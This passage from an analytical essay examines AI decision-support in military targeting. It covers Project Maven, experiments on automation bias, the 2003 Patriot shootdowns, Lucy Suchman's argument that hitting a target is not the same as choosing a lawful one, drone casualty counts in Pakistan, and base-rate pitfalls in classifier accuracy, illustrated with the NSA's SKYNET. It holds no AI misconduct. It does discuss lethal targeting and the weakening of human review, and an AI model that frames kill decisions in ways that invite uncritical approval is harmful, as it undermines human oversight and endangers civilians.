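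The pace shows how little time officers would have for each target if commanders used Maven's full capacity without adding reviewers. It doesn't show that American officers had only seconds for each one. Reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve names from a system called Lavender are disputed.

### Do operators question or ratify?

The international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey argued in July 2026 that software like Maven changes how officers judge targets even if they still approve every strike. Speed leaves officers less time to deliberate, and scale gives them many more decisions to make. The lawyers say that cognitive outsourcing, their term for relying on software to filter and frame information, adds to both problems. Officers tend to accept the result uncritically, especially when a language model presents it in fluent prose.

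Woodcock and Dorsey describe the result as a choice architecture, meaning a setting that influences people's choices without removing any options. An officer can always reject a target, but a busy one will probably approve more if approval takes a click and a well-founded rejection takes an hour of research. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that operators increasingly approve what the software produces instead of questioning the intelligence behind it. They also fear that hasty checks will come to count as legally reasonable.

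They therefore defend friction, the delays that give people room to doubt and verify. Maven's supporters see the same delays as mostly waste. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. He has a point, because fetching a printout from another terminal does nothing to verify a target. But an analyst who has to copy a location from one system into another may notice that the two disagree, which a merged map could hide.

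Woodcock and Dorsey infer all this from the design of the software and the reported pace, without observing operators at work. Their figure for the first 96 hours is also about two and a half times CENTCOM's. Correcting it doesn't refute their argument, which depends on how many proposals each reviewer has to assess, and that number is not public. Manson, who interviewed people involved in Maven, also thinks officers are gradually losing the ability to cross-check. Experiments can test at least some of these claims about how people behave.

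### Experiments on automation bias

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people reject a machine's advice even though they have good reason to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to the enemy, and some of its features were hard or impossible to see.

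After most of their answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member and could change them. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised it by less than two.

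A change of answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right, and very few participants can have had any experience of targeting. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed both problems. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

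In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These rates appear to be shares of all trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and background in AI gives 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public's rate hardly differed between the two.

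Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they take this as a sign that algorithm aversion is the more common problem. That figure is probably misleading because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those trials, a cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, the expected number of trials with advice is about 524, close to the 516 in the analysis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

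The result for wrong advice suggests that training may help. But cadets are not yet officers, and they differ from the public in much more than training. They also answered before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven starts from the yellow box. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no warning.

Better software might not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a system is nearly always right, its users have little reason to keep checking.

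In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a civilian experiment, participants with more at stake deferred to wrong AI advice more often, though this was only a trend. Those who took longer more often kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more good advice. More time may therefore prevent some wrong strikes but also cause some real targets to be missed. It is hard to know how far this applies to a military headquarters. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such research, found that 45% of studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise and about a third only simulated the AI.

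### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The system mistook the first, a British Tornado, for a missile, and both crew members died. About ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of failures by people and machines. The Patriot's automatic tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both failed, and the army routinely relied on the automatic settings. British investigators found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The investigators thought that if this crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

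The crew did what the army had trained them to do, so it would be a stretch to call this a purely psychological bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about decision-support systems. If standard procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people responsible for those procedures are at fault. Teaching operators to be sceptical would not help much if their orders still rewarded speed.

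More distrust of machines would not have prevented every such disaster, though. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The paper, which studies both Army and Navy air defence, recommends better training, design and procedures.

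The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews both had very little time to decide and thought they were under attack. Their mistakes are therefore more relevant to the 4,000 dynamic targets in Iran than to buildings that had been on CENTCOM's list for years.

### Does the software free time for judgement?

The military replies that people approve every strike. "You always have the human who will analyze the situation," Stanley said in May 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Stanley argued that people and machines both make mistakes alone, and a good team of the two would make fewer. The software does the fast processing, which leaves people to consider the context and the law.

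Speed can be useful without weakening anyone's judgement of a target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, as saying that AI cut the time needed to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Patricia Brennan, the Air Force officer who wrote the analysis, still insists that analysts need to know when to question the AI.

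Whether officers get more time to think depends on what commanders do with the time software saves. Taken literally, Cukor's percentages mean that a target requiring 100 minutes of work once took 97 minutes of data gathering and three of analysis. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes and the staff and number of targets stay the same, analysts could spend 93 minutes thinking about each target. But if commanders attack ten times as many targets, the same analysts have ten minutes for each and still spend only three of them thinking.

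The public evidence suggests that commanders have used at least some of the time software saves to handle more targets and reduce staff. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in targets on the first day in Iran, and the army's exercise cell had about a hundredth of its predecessor's staff. This is evidence against assuming that saved time automatically goes into judgement, though it doesn't prove that reviews in Iran were shallow.

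The Pentagon could probably settle much of this from its own records. Logs of when officers opened, questioned and approved each target would show whether reviews became longer or shorter after Maven was introduced, and whether officers opened the original reports or only the summary. But the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance in the war. The Pentagon did disclose that use of Maven's language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a day, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the results.

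An exercise with planted errors would be more informative than the logs. Airport security services already test their screeners with images of fake weapons. The Pentagon could slip known mistakes, such as a base that has become a clinic, into a list of proposed targets and count how many the reviewers catch. It would have to vary the pace and give some reviewers the same data without the software's recommendation. The results would support Stanley if reviewers caught as many errors at 1,000 targets a day as at 300 and did at least as well with the recommendation as without it. They would support Woodcock and Dorsey if reviewers caught fewer errors as the pace rose or did worse with the recommendation.

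## What does Suchman mean by the reinvention of accuracy?

An exercise with planted errors works only if the people who plant them know which targets are wrong. This is easy to know about a clinic but much harder to know about a man whose phone has often been near fighters' phones, because people may agree on all the facts about him and still disagree about whether he is a lawful target. Lucy Suchman's 2020 article is largely about people like him.

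Suchman uses "the reinvention of accuracy" to mean that the US military has carried a standard of accuracy over from nuclear missiles to counterterrorism. The planners of a nuclear attack knew which base they wanted to hit and had difficulty hitting it, whereas the hard part of counterterrorism is knowing whom to aim at. Suchman thinks that praise for accurate weapons hides this change.

### What missile tests can prove

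Suchman's title refers to *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. American long-range missiles used inertial guidance, in which onboard instruments measure the missile's movements and work out its position without any outside signal. Engineers couldn't test these missiles on real targets such as Moscow. They had to estimate the missiles' accuracy from test flights and calculations, and then persuade other people that they would be as accurate in a real attack.

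Confidence in a weapon therefore depends on whether people judge its tests to be similar enough to real use, a point Spinardi (2008) takes from MacKenzie in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*. People often disagree about whether the tests are similar enough. In *Reading Response*, a short commentary on MacKenzie's book, Loukissas (2006) notes that people used the uncertainty about missile accuracy to argue for manned bombers, larger warheads and cancelling the MX missile.

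Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, places the reception of MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* in the 1990s disputes between scientific realists and social critics of science. MacKenzie himself accepted that people cannot shape the material world at will, although his title may suggest that engineers simply made accuracy up. Loukissas still complains that if technical facts are inseparable from politics, MacKenzie's own findings may be no better founded than anyone else's. Suchman needs only a modest version of MacKenzie's argument, in which an accuracy figure comes from particular tests and someone has to judge how well those tests match the conditions of war.

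Spinardi's own case comes close to Suchman's concern. In 1999 and 2000 the United States tried three times to hit a dummy warhead in space with an interceptor, and succeeded once. Dummy warheads in these tests typically carried a GPS transmitter or a radar beacon, which helped the defenders guide the interceptor until its own sensor took over. The Pentagon's chief tester, Philip Coyle, told Congress that the decoys looked so unlike the warhead in infrared that the interceptor could easily tell them apart. Even if the interceptor had hit the warhead all three times, the tests would not have shown that it could find one among realistic decoys.

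Critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative had raised the same difficulty in the 1980s, including David Parnas, whose distinction between meeting a specification and having the right specification Suchman had already used in her work on autonomy. In the 2020 article she adds that recognising a threat became a key problem for the plan, especially as its systems grew more automated. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* explains why testing could not easily solve this problem. Even a slight change in operating conditions can produce new errors in complex software. Engineers make such software reliable by using it and correcting the errors that turn up, but they cannot do this for a nuclear war before one happens.

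Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, finds a similar gap in recent American exercises that link sensors to weapons, such as the Army's Project Convergence. The details are not public, but the exercises take place in a bounded environment with targets that the organisers designated beforehand, so they can show how quickly a force finds and hits a target but not whether it would have chosen the right one.

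### The central claim

Suchman argues that claims of accuracy depend on a "systematic conflation" of how well a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target was legitimate. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, Suchman (2025) credits this point to the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who wrote in *A Theory of the Drone* that the power to destroy precisely whomever you wish does not make you any better at telling who is a legitimate target.

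Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials who call a strike accurate usually mean that the weapon hit what its operators had designated.
2. A strike can be lawful only if the designated target was a legitimate one.
3. Hitting the designated target is no evidence that it was legitimate.
4. In US counterterrorism, legitimacy has become harder to judge, because ethnic and behavioural profiles have taken the place of uniforms, and officials call a threat imminent without evidence of a planned attack.
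5. Automated analysis relies on the same profiles, so it repeats and spreads their errors.
6. Automation will therefore make these operations worse.

Hitting a target accurately does not make it a legitimate target. That point is hard to dispute and needs no battlefield evidence. The claims about profiles and automation are open to dispute, because they concern how US forces have fought and what software does to their decisions. Suchman spends most of the article trying to support them.

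Suchman's best example of an official confusing precision with identification is John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who praised the drone's ability to strike precisely and said in 2012 that "never before has there been a weapon that allows us to distinguish" so well between a terrorist and innocent civilians. The precision of the missile does not support this claim about identification. But the claim is not entirely confused, because a drone also carries a camera, and Brennan could reasonably think that watching a house for hours before firing helps the crew recognise people.

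Suchman's question about legitimacy also covers poor identification and invalid categories. She seldom separates the two, but the difference matters a great deal when she turns to automation.

### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is soldiers' term for the knowledge they need to choose a target. The most cited account of it comes from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* lists its three levels as perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean for your goals, and projecting what they will do next. A drone crew might notice a truck, conclude that it is carrying supplies, and expect it to reach a checkpoint in twenty minutes. Military analysts consider this awareness necessary for obeying the laws of war, because soldiers cannot spare civilians they fail to recognise.

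In Endsley's model, people can take a shortcut by matching a situation to the closest type they already know. Endsley and a co-author describe this in a 1997 report for the Air Force, which Suchman discusses in *Imaginaries of omniscience*. The match need not be exact and can be almost instantaneous, which lets a fighter pilot react in time. The same shortcut could also lead someone to mistake a wedding party for an armed convoy.

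Suchman objects that the model treats the enemy as something already out there, which better sensors will reveal. She prefers the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad's idea of an apparatus as the whole arrangement, including the observers, that makes it possible to tell one thing from another. In physics, the set-up of an experiment determines whether light behaves like a wave or like particles. In the Airwars story, Christo counted as a member of the enemy army because he scored 7. If the army targeting him had set the threshold at 8, he would not have become a target, even though nothing about him would have been different.

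It is unclear how much Suchman's argument depends on Barad. Suchman sometimes writes as if nobody belonged to a category such as "militant" until someone sorted people into it. Yet she also writes that US forces misrecognised people they killed, and in 2025 she appeals to "truths on the ground". A force can mistake a farmer for a fighter only if he really was a farmer. The argument is easier to defend if it claims only that there are facts about who takes part in the fighting and that an army's categories may fit them badly. This version also avoids the complaint Loukissas made about MacKenzie.

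### From movement to intent

Activity-based intelligence means watching what people do to find enemies who wear no uniform. Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted it in 2013, comparing intelligence work to searching the ocean for an object that might or might not be a fish. She hoped that patterns of activity would help analysts find what mattered in the vast amount of drone video. Edwin Tse of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman wrote in a slide quoted by Suchman that, where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible".

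Aircraft film an area long enough to establish what is normal there. Software then looks for departures from that norm, and analysts treat these departures as clues to what people intend. Suchman points out that this approach suits software well because it reduces activity to movement, and movement to measurable changes between video frames.

A pickup that leaves a village at three in the morning may be carrying weapons, vegetables or a woman in labour, and from above its track looks the same in each case. The software could record every movement correctly and the data would still contain no evidence of what anyone meant to do.

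Judging people by their actions is acceptable in principle, and the law does it with civilians who join the fighting. Drone footage of someone burying a bomb in a road is strong evidence of hostile intent. An unusual journey or a call to a suspect's phone is much weaker evidence, but Suchman argues that US forces came to treat mere association as enough.

Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive who then chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, supported Project Maven but gave another reason for doubt in 2017. He said that learning algorithms need enormous numbers of examples and that terrorism is very rare, which makes it a far harder subject for them than traffic.

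Some of the best evidence in Suchman's article has little to do with algorithms and comes from Jon Lindsay's ethnography of a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. Lindsay, who later wrote with Goldfarb about prediction and judgement, belonged to the task force. It had a bias towards direct action, meaning raids and similar attacks, so its staff kept producing targets. Lindsay found that this reinforced their narrow view of the province and distracted them from dealing with the people who mattered there. More data would have given such a unit more targets without necessarily improving its understanding of Anbar.

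### The strikes in Uruzgan and Kunduz

In 2010 US forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed 23 unarmed Afghans they had mistaken for a threat. The *Los Angeles Times* later obtained the official transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations, and several scholars have studied the incident in detail. The geographer Derek Gregory describes a scattered and noisy network of air and ground forces trying to make a "positive identification" of a danger to American troops nearby. He argues that the video feeds made distant viewers feel close to those troops but not to the Afghans on the screen.

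The political theorist Lauren Wilcox concludes that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when the people watching already feel that those they see are dangerous. Uruzgan is good evidence that expectations can override what is on the screen, but weaker evidence that better images never help, since a clear enough view might have made someone hesitate.

People made the mistake in Uruzgan, so supporters of automation can also cite it as a reason to replace people with machines. Suchman answers that if soldiers so often misread such situations, it is indefensible to assume that programmers could specify those situations for a machine. Like her earlier argument about specification, this answer is weaker against software that learns from examples.

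A 2009 NATO strike, which Suchman takes from a study by Christiane Wilke, supports her argument better. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks that got stuck on a sandbank near Kunduz, and a crowd gathered round them. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander, at first had only grainy video from a bomber high above. When the bomber left to refuel, he could get more aircraft only by reporting an imminent threat to troops in contact with the enemy, but there were no troops at the sandbank. The pilots who arrived questioned the order repeatedly, and a controller insisted that, according to intelligence, "everybody down there is hostile". The bombs killed more than 100 people, and Suchman thinks the great majority would arguably count as civilians.

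Better cameras might have strengthened the pilots' doubts, but they would not have corrected a report of endangered troops who did not exist or the decision to treat an entire crowd as the enemy.

### Who were the dead in Pakistan?

Individual strikes cannot show how common such errors are, so Suchman turns to the people US drones killed in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015.

| Category | Deaths | Share of all deaths |
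|---|---|---|
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| High-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Other | 2,565 | 76.8% |
| Total | 3,341 | |

The four categories come from a chart by the design studio Pitch Interactive. Popular Science's *Who Are The Casualties Of America's Drone Strikes?* quotes the studio's Wesley Grubbs, who called the "other" category a "very grey zone". Many bodies were beyond recognition, or reports from the ground conflicted. Grubbs believed many of these people were civilians but did not have enough data to separate them from the rest.

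"Other" therefore means that nobody outside the US government could establish these people's status, not that the CIA made 2,565 mistakes. An ordinary Taliban fighter would fall into this group because he was not a high-value target, but he might still have been a lawful target. On these figures, at least 724 of the dead, or 22%, were children or other civilians. If everyone in "other" was a civilian too, the share was 98%. The table gives no way to narrow that range. It also doesn't separate a farmer whom the CIA mistook for a militant from one who died because a militant was next door, and only the first would be an error of identification.

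The two ends of the range come from two rules for counting the dead. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under that rule, nearly everyone in "other" counts as a combatant, and the civilian share stays close to 22%. In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Suchman proposes the reverse, that governments should presume all the dead innocent until they can prove otherwise, which puts the civilian share at 98%. The administration's rule made it very hard for a strike to look like a mistake. If a missile killed ten unidentified military-age men, the record would show ten combatants, and the strike's apparent accuracy would come mostly from the definition of a combatant.

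Suchman credits her figures to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, but the Bureau's own published count was rather different. Its *Only 4% of drone victims in Pakistan named as al Qaeda members* (2014) counts 2,379 deaths by October 2014. Pitch Interactive had already counted more than 3,000 when Popular Science covered its chart, so the later end date of Suchman's figures cannot explain the gap. The two counts probably treat conflicting reports differently.

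The journalists had found names for 704 of the dead. Reports linked 295 of them to an armed group and identified 84 as members of al Qaeda. The 4% in the headline is 84 out of all 2,379 deaths. Among the 704 named, the share is 12%, as the Bureau later clarified. Neither number is an error rate, because the United States also claimed a right to attack the Taliban and "associated forces". We also can't assume that the named people resemble the rest, since a commander's death is more likely to make the news.

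The count is hard to reconcile with the claim by John Kerry, then Secretary of State, that the United States fired only at "confirmed terrorist targets at the highest level". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found only 111 of the dead described as senior commanders of any group. A White House spokeswoman replied that strikes went ahead only with "near-certainty" that no civilians would die.

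Leaked CIA records probably support Suchman better than her table does. They cover strikes from 2006 to 2008 and from 2010 to 2011, and they list hundreds of the dead simply as Afghan or Pakistani fighters, or as "unknown". Journalists may fail to discover what an intelligence agency knows, but in these cases the agency itself apparently did not know who the dead were.

All of this happened before Project Maven began. The Pakistan record is evidence about how the United States chose targets with drones, informants and phone data, and about how little it disclosed, but it cannot show what machine learning would have changed.

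### The "ISIS pickup truck"

Suchman uses Maven's early training data as an example of how doubtful categories can get into software. People built the first dataset by labelling 150,000 images by hand, using 38 classes of object. The Pentagon did not publish the list, but Suchman later named one of the classes as "ISIS pickup truck". She said in a March 2026 lecture that we could all recognise the truck, but that its belonging to ISIS "is not something that the object itself carries with it", according to the UT Austin School of Information's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026).

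If the images were spread evenly, there would be about 3,900 for each class, which may be plenty for learning what a pickup looks like from the air. Some trucks also have a flag or a mounted gun, but one that fighters have just borrowed looks the same as it did when its owner drove it to market. Extra images would not help unless the people who labelled them had some other way of knowing who was inside.

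Developers call such labels "ground truth" and test a model by how often it agrees with them. Suchman contrasts these labels with the truths on the ground, by which she means the lives and relationships of the people in the pictures. If the people who labelled the images were wrong about whose trucks these were, a model could score highly by repeating their mistakes.

Suchman does not know whether the labels were wrong. She asks what made a truck an ISIS truck, but only the Pentagon could answer, and it claimed that all 5,000 documents about Google's work on Maven were exempt from disclosure. Labeling a truck could contribute to a decision to attack it, but was not itself that decision.

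### Does automation have to make targeting worse?

Suchman concludes that automated data analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that are already discriminatory, because they depend on profiling, and indiscriminate, because they fail to follow the laws of war. Suchman repeats the conclusion just as firmly in a short version for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog.

Her evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. She reports that US counterterrorism strikes doubled after Donald Trump took office in 2017. That March, the government exempted parts of Somalia and Yemen from Obama's rules for protecting civilians. Those were political decisions, and Project Maven did not exist until April, so a government can loosen its rules without help from AI.

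Robert Work, who founded Maven, argued the opposite in 2021. He cited a Center for Naval Analyses study of what he thought were almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. By his account, misidentification caused half of the cases in which forces hit a non-combatant or a protected site, and humans made all of those mistakes. Work's hypothesis, which he said was still "to be proven", was that AI would identify targets better, and he called it a moral imperative to find out.

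Suchman replied in 2025 that it takes "magical thinking" to expect automated systems to overcome the limits of the knowledge that goes into them. The argument is right about bad categories, which more data cannot repair, but much less convincing about a soldier who mistakes a tractor for a tank at dusk. The people who label training images have more time than the soldier did, and may know what the object turned out to be, so software could learn to do better. It could also check every proposed target against a list of hospitals. We can't tell from Work's 50% how many of the mistakes software might prevent, and the hypothesis still needs testing. But Suchman gives no good reason to think that it would fail for every kind of target.

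She describes the danger more carefully with the phrase "algorithmic intensification", which her colleague Andrew Clement suggested as a better reading of the abbreviation AI. It implies that software strengthens what an organisation already does, which could be disastrous for a unit like Lindsay's in Anbar. Even if software halved the proportion of wrong designations, a force that designated ten times as many targets would make five times as many mistakes. But a force that updated its maps and investigated its errors could, in principle, use software to do both more thoroughly.

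Whether the United States would do so depends on its institutions, and Suchman has some grounds for pessimism. Azmat Khan of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes between 2014 and 2018. She found that the military often failed to detect civilians, investigate on the ground or learn from what had gone wrong. Automation would probably make things worse in an organisation like that, which is a serious warning but a weaker claim than "can only".

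### Wars between uniformed armies

Nearly all of Suchman's evidence comes from counterterrorism, where, she says, profiling has replaced uniforms as the way to identify enemies. Target categories are usually much sounder when two regular armies fight. A Russian tank in a Russian column is a military objective, so recognising it correctly also settles most of the question of whether it is a legitimate target.

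In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, a short essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Suchman mentions Ukrainian drones that, according to their developers in October 2023, could identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. She objects that militaries do not publish the details outsiders would need to judge whether such systems are valid. Her complaint is fair, but for tanks and rocket launchers the main uncertainty is how often the software recognises them correctly, and realistic tests could reduce that uncertainty.

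In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Suchman said that robots have worked well where people have effectively closed the world around them, as on an assembly line or in an Amazon warehouse. Two fleets on an otherwise empty sea are closer to those closed conditions than an army in a town full of people.

A uniform does not always show that its wearer is a lawful target, though. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets, even though they are still in uniform. Buildings are even harder to classify, because a school may move into one that an army has left. The United States and Iran both have regular armed forces, but that did not protect the school in Minab. Suchman's argument therefore applies to conventional wars too, but mainly to people and places whose status can change without visible signs.

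### How others have used the argument

The argument predates the 2020 article. In *Tracking and Targeting*, Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) questioned whether security technologies can identify legitimate targets as their promoters claim. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) turned from the battlefield to universities and studied Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, especially those addressed to AI researchers.

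Other scholars have mostly endorsed the thesis, but in stronger or weaker versions. The Intimacies of Remote Warfare project at Utrecht University concludes from it that no technical improvement can overcome the problem of identifying targets by loosely defined criteria. Suchman defends this part of the thesis best. Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War* adopts the stronger conclusion that automation compounds existing problems and does not improve accuracy. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) borrows the phrase "reinvention of accuracy" for a broader argument about datafication, the conversion of people's lives into data that others can analyse and act on. Fitzgerald argues that data analysis favours action because its purpose is to pre-empt what someone might do. *Probabilities towards death* makes a parallel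 argument that American military algorithms turn ethical dilemmas into quantities to calculate.

Suchman has noticed that some armed forces now defend algorithmic targeting on grounds other than accuracy. In 2025 she wrote that Israel's bombardment of Gaza had shifted the argument to the speed of destruction, and she quoted the Israeli military spokesman Daniel Hagari as saying that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". If an army argues this way, the confusion she described in 2020 no longer explains how it justifies its strikes. American officials, including Stanley, still defend algorithmic targeting by arguing that it is accurate.

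## What does an accuracy figure for a targeting system measure?

The same targeting system can score high on one measure of accuracy and low on another. In the invented example below, software with an overall accuracy of 94.9% is wrong about nearly three out of four people it flags.

### How close weapons land

Engineers usually state a weapon's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. About half of all missiles with a CEP of five metres should land within five metres of their aim point.

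The other half land farther away, and how much farther depends on how the misses scatter. If they scatter equally in every direction and follow a bell curve, the share of shots that land within a distance *r* is

1 − 0.5^((*r* ÷ CEP)²).

A missile's circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the target within which half the missiles land. If the impacts follow a circular normal distribution centred on the target, about 94% land within twice the CEP. With a CEP of five metres, roughly 60 missiles in every 1,000 would land more than ten metres off. That number could be higher in war, for example if the enemy jams satellite navigation and the testers did not jam it.

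None of this depends on what is at the aim point.

### How to score a classifier

A classifier is software that sorts people or objects into categories. Suppose one is used to identify members of an armed group. It flags some people and not others, and it can be right or wrong about each person.

| | In the category | Not in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives (*TP*) | False positives (*FP*) |
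| Not flagged | False negatives (*FN*) | True negatives (*TN*) |

Four common measures use these counts in different ways:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (*TP* + *TN*) ÷ everyone |
| Share of real targets found | *TP* ÷ (*TP* + *FN*) |
| False alarm rate | *FP* ÷ (*FP* + *TN*) |
| Share of flags that are correct | *TP* ÷ (*TP* + *FP*) |

"Real targets" here only means members of the category. Whether an army may attack them is a separate matter.

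In an invented example, an army runs its software on 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 belong to the category. The software correctly flags 90% of those 20,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000.

| | In the category | Not in the category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The software is right about 949,000 of 1,000,000 people, so its overall accuracy is 94.9%. But only 18,000 of the 67,000 people it flags, or 27%, belong to the category. A program that flagged nobody would have an overall accuracy of 98%.

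The false alarms swamp the correct flags because people outside the category outnumber those inside it by 49 to 1. If *p* is the share of the population in the category, *s* the share of real targets found and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The next table keeps the same software, with *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, and changes only the population.

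| Share of people in the category | Overall accuracy | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95.0% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 94.9% | 27% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 82% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, and it even falls slightly as the flags become more reliable. An army could be badly misled if it tests its software near the front, where one adult in five is a fighter, and then uses it in a city where one in 500 is. The same question of what was counted applies to the error rate of about 10% that journalists have reported for Israel's Lavender.

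### From the right category to a lawful target

So far the example has treated everyone in the category as a lawful target. Now suppose the law protects 30% of them from attack, perhaps because the category is "affiliated with the armed group" and includes its cooks and clerks. Suppose also that the software finds protected and unprotected members at the same rate, and that no one it flags from outside the category is a lawful target. Of the 18,000 people it flags correctly, 12,600 are then lawful targets, or about 19% of all 67,000 people flagged.

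Better software could raise this figure, but only up to a point. If the software produced no false alarms, it would flag 18,000 people, all of them in the category, and its overall accuracy would be 99.8%. The law would still protect 5,400 of those people. They would be flagged because of how the category is defined, which is the problem Suchman has in mind when she separates hitting a target from choosing a lawful one.

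People can review a flag before it leads to an attack. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten false alarms and kept every correct flag, the share of correct flags would rise from 27% to 79%. But reviewers need time and evidence of their own. At ten minutes each, 67,000 reviews would take more than 11,000 hours. And if reviewers checked only whether each person was affiliated with the group, they would uphold the flags on all 5,400 protected members.

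### SKYNET and the couriers

Most classifiers give each person a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which people are flagged. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the people the army is looking for. *SKYNET* (2012), a leaked slide presentation from the US National Security Agency, contains test figures from a real search that involved this trade-off.

The NSA wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders among about 55 million phones in Pakistan, using records of where the phones went and how their owners used them. Another set of NSA slides on SKYNET lists some of the behaviour that interested the analysts, such as often swapping SIM cards or switching a phone off, and receiving calls without making any.

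The NSA had phone data for only seven known couriers. In each round of its test, it left one courier out and trained the software on the other six, along with a random selection of other phones. Then it checked whether the software could pick out the missing courier. The software used a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The NSA assumed that none of the randomly chosen phones belonged to a courier, which is reasonable if couriers are rare.

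At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000. With more training data, the rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones.

The slides don't show how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the software would find 500 of them. About 0.5% of its flags would be correct at the higher false alarm rate, and about 10% at the lower one.

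The share of couriers found is also very uncertain, because there are only seven. If a test finds four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 18% to 90%.

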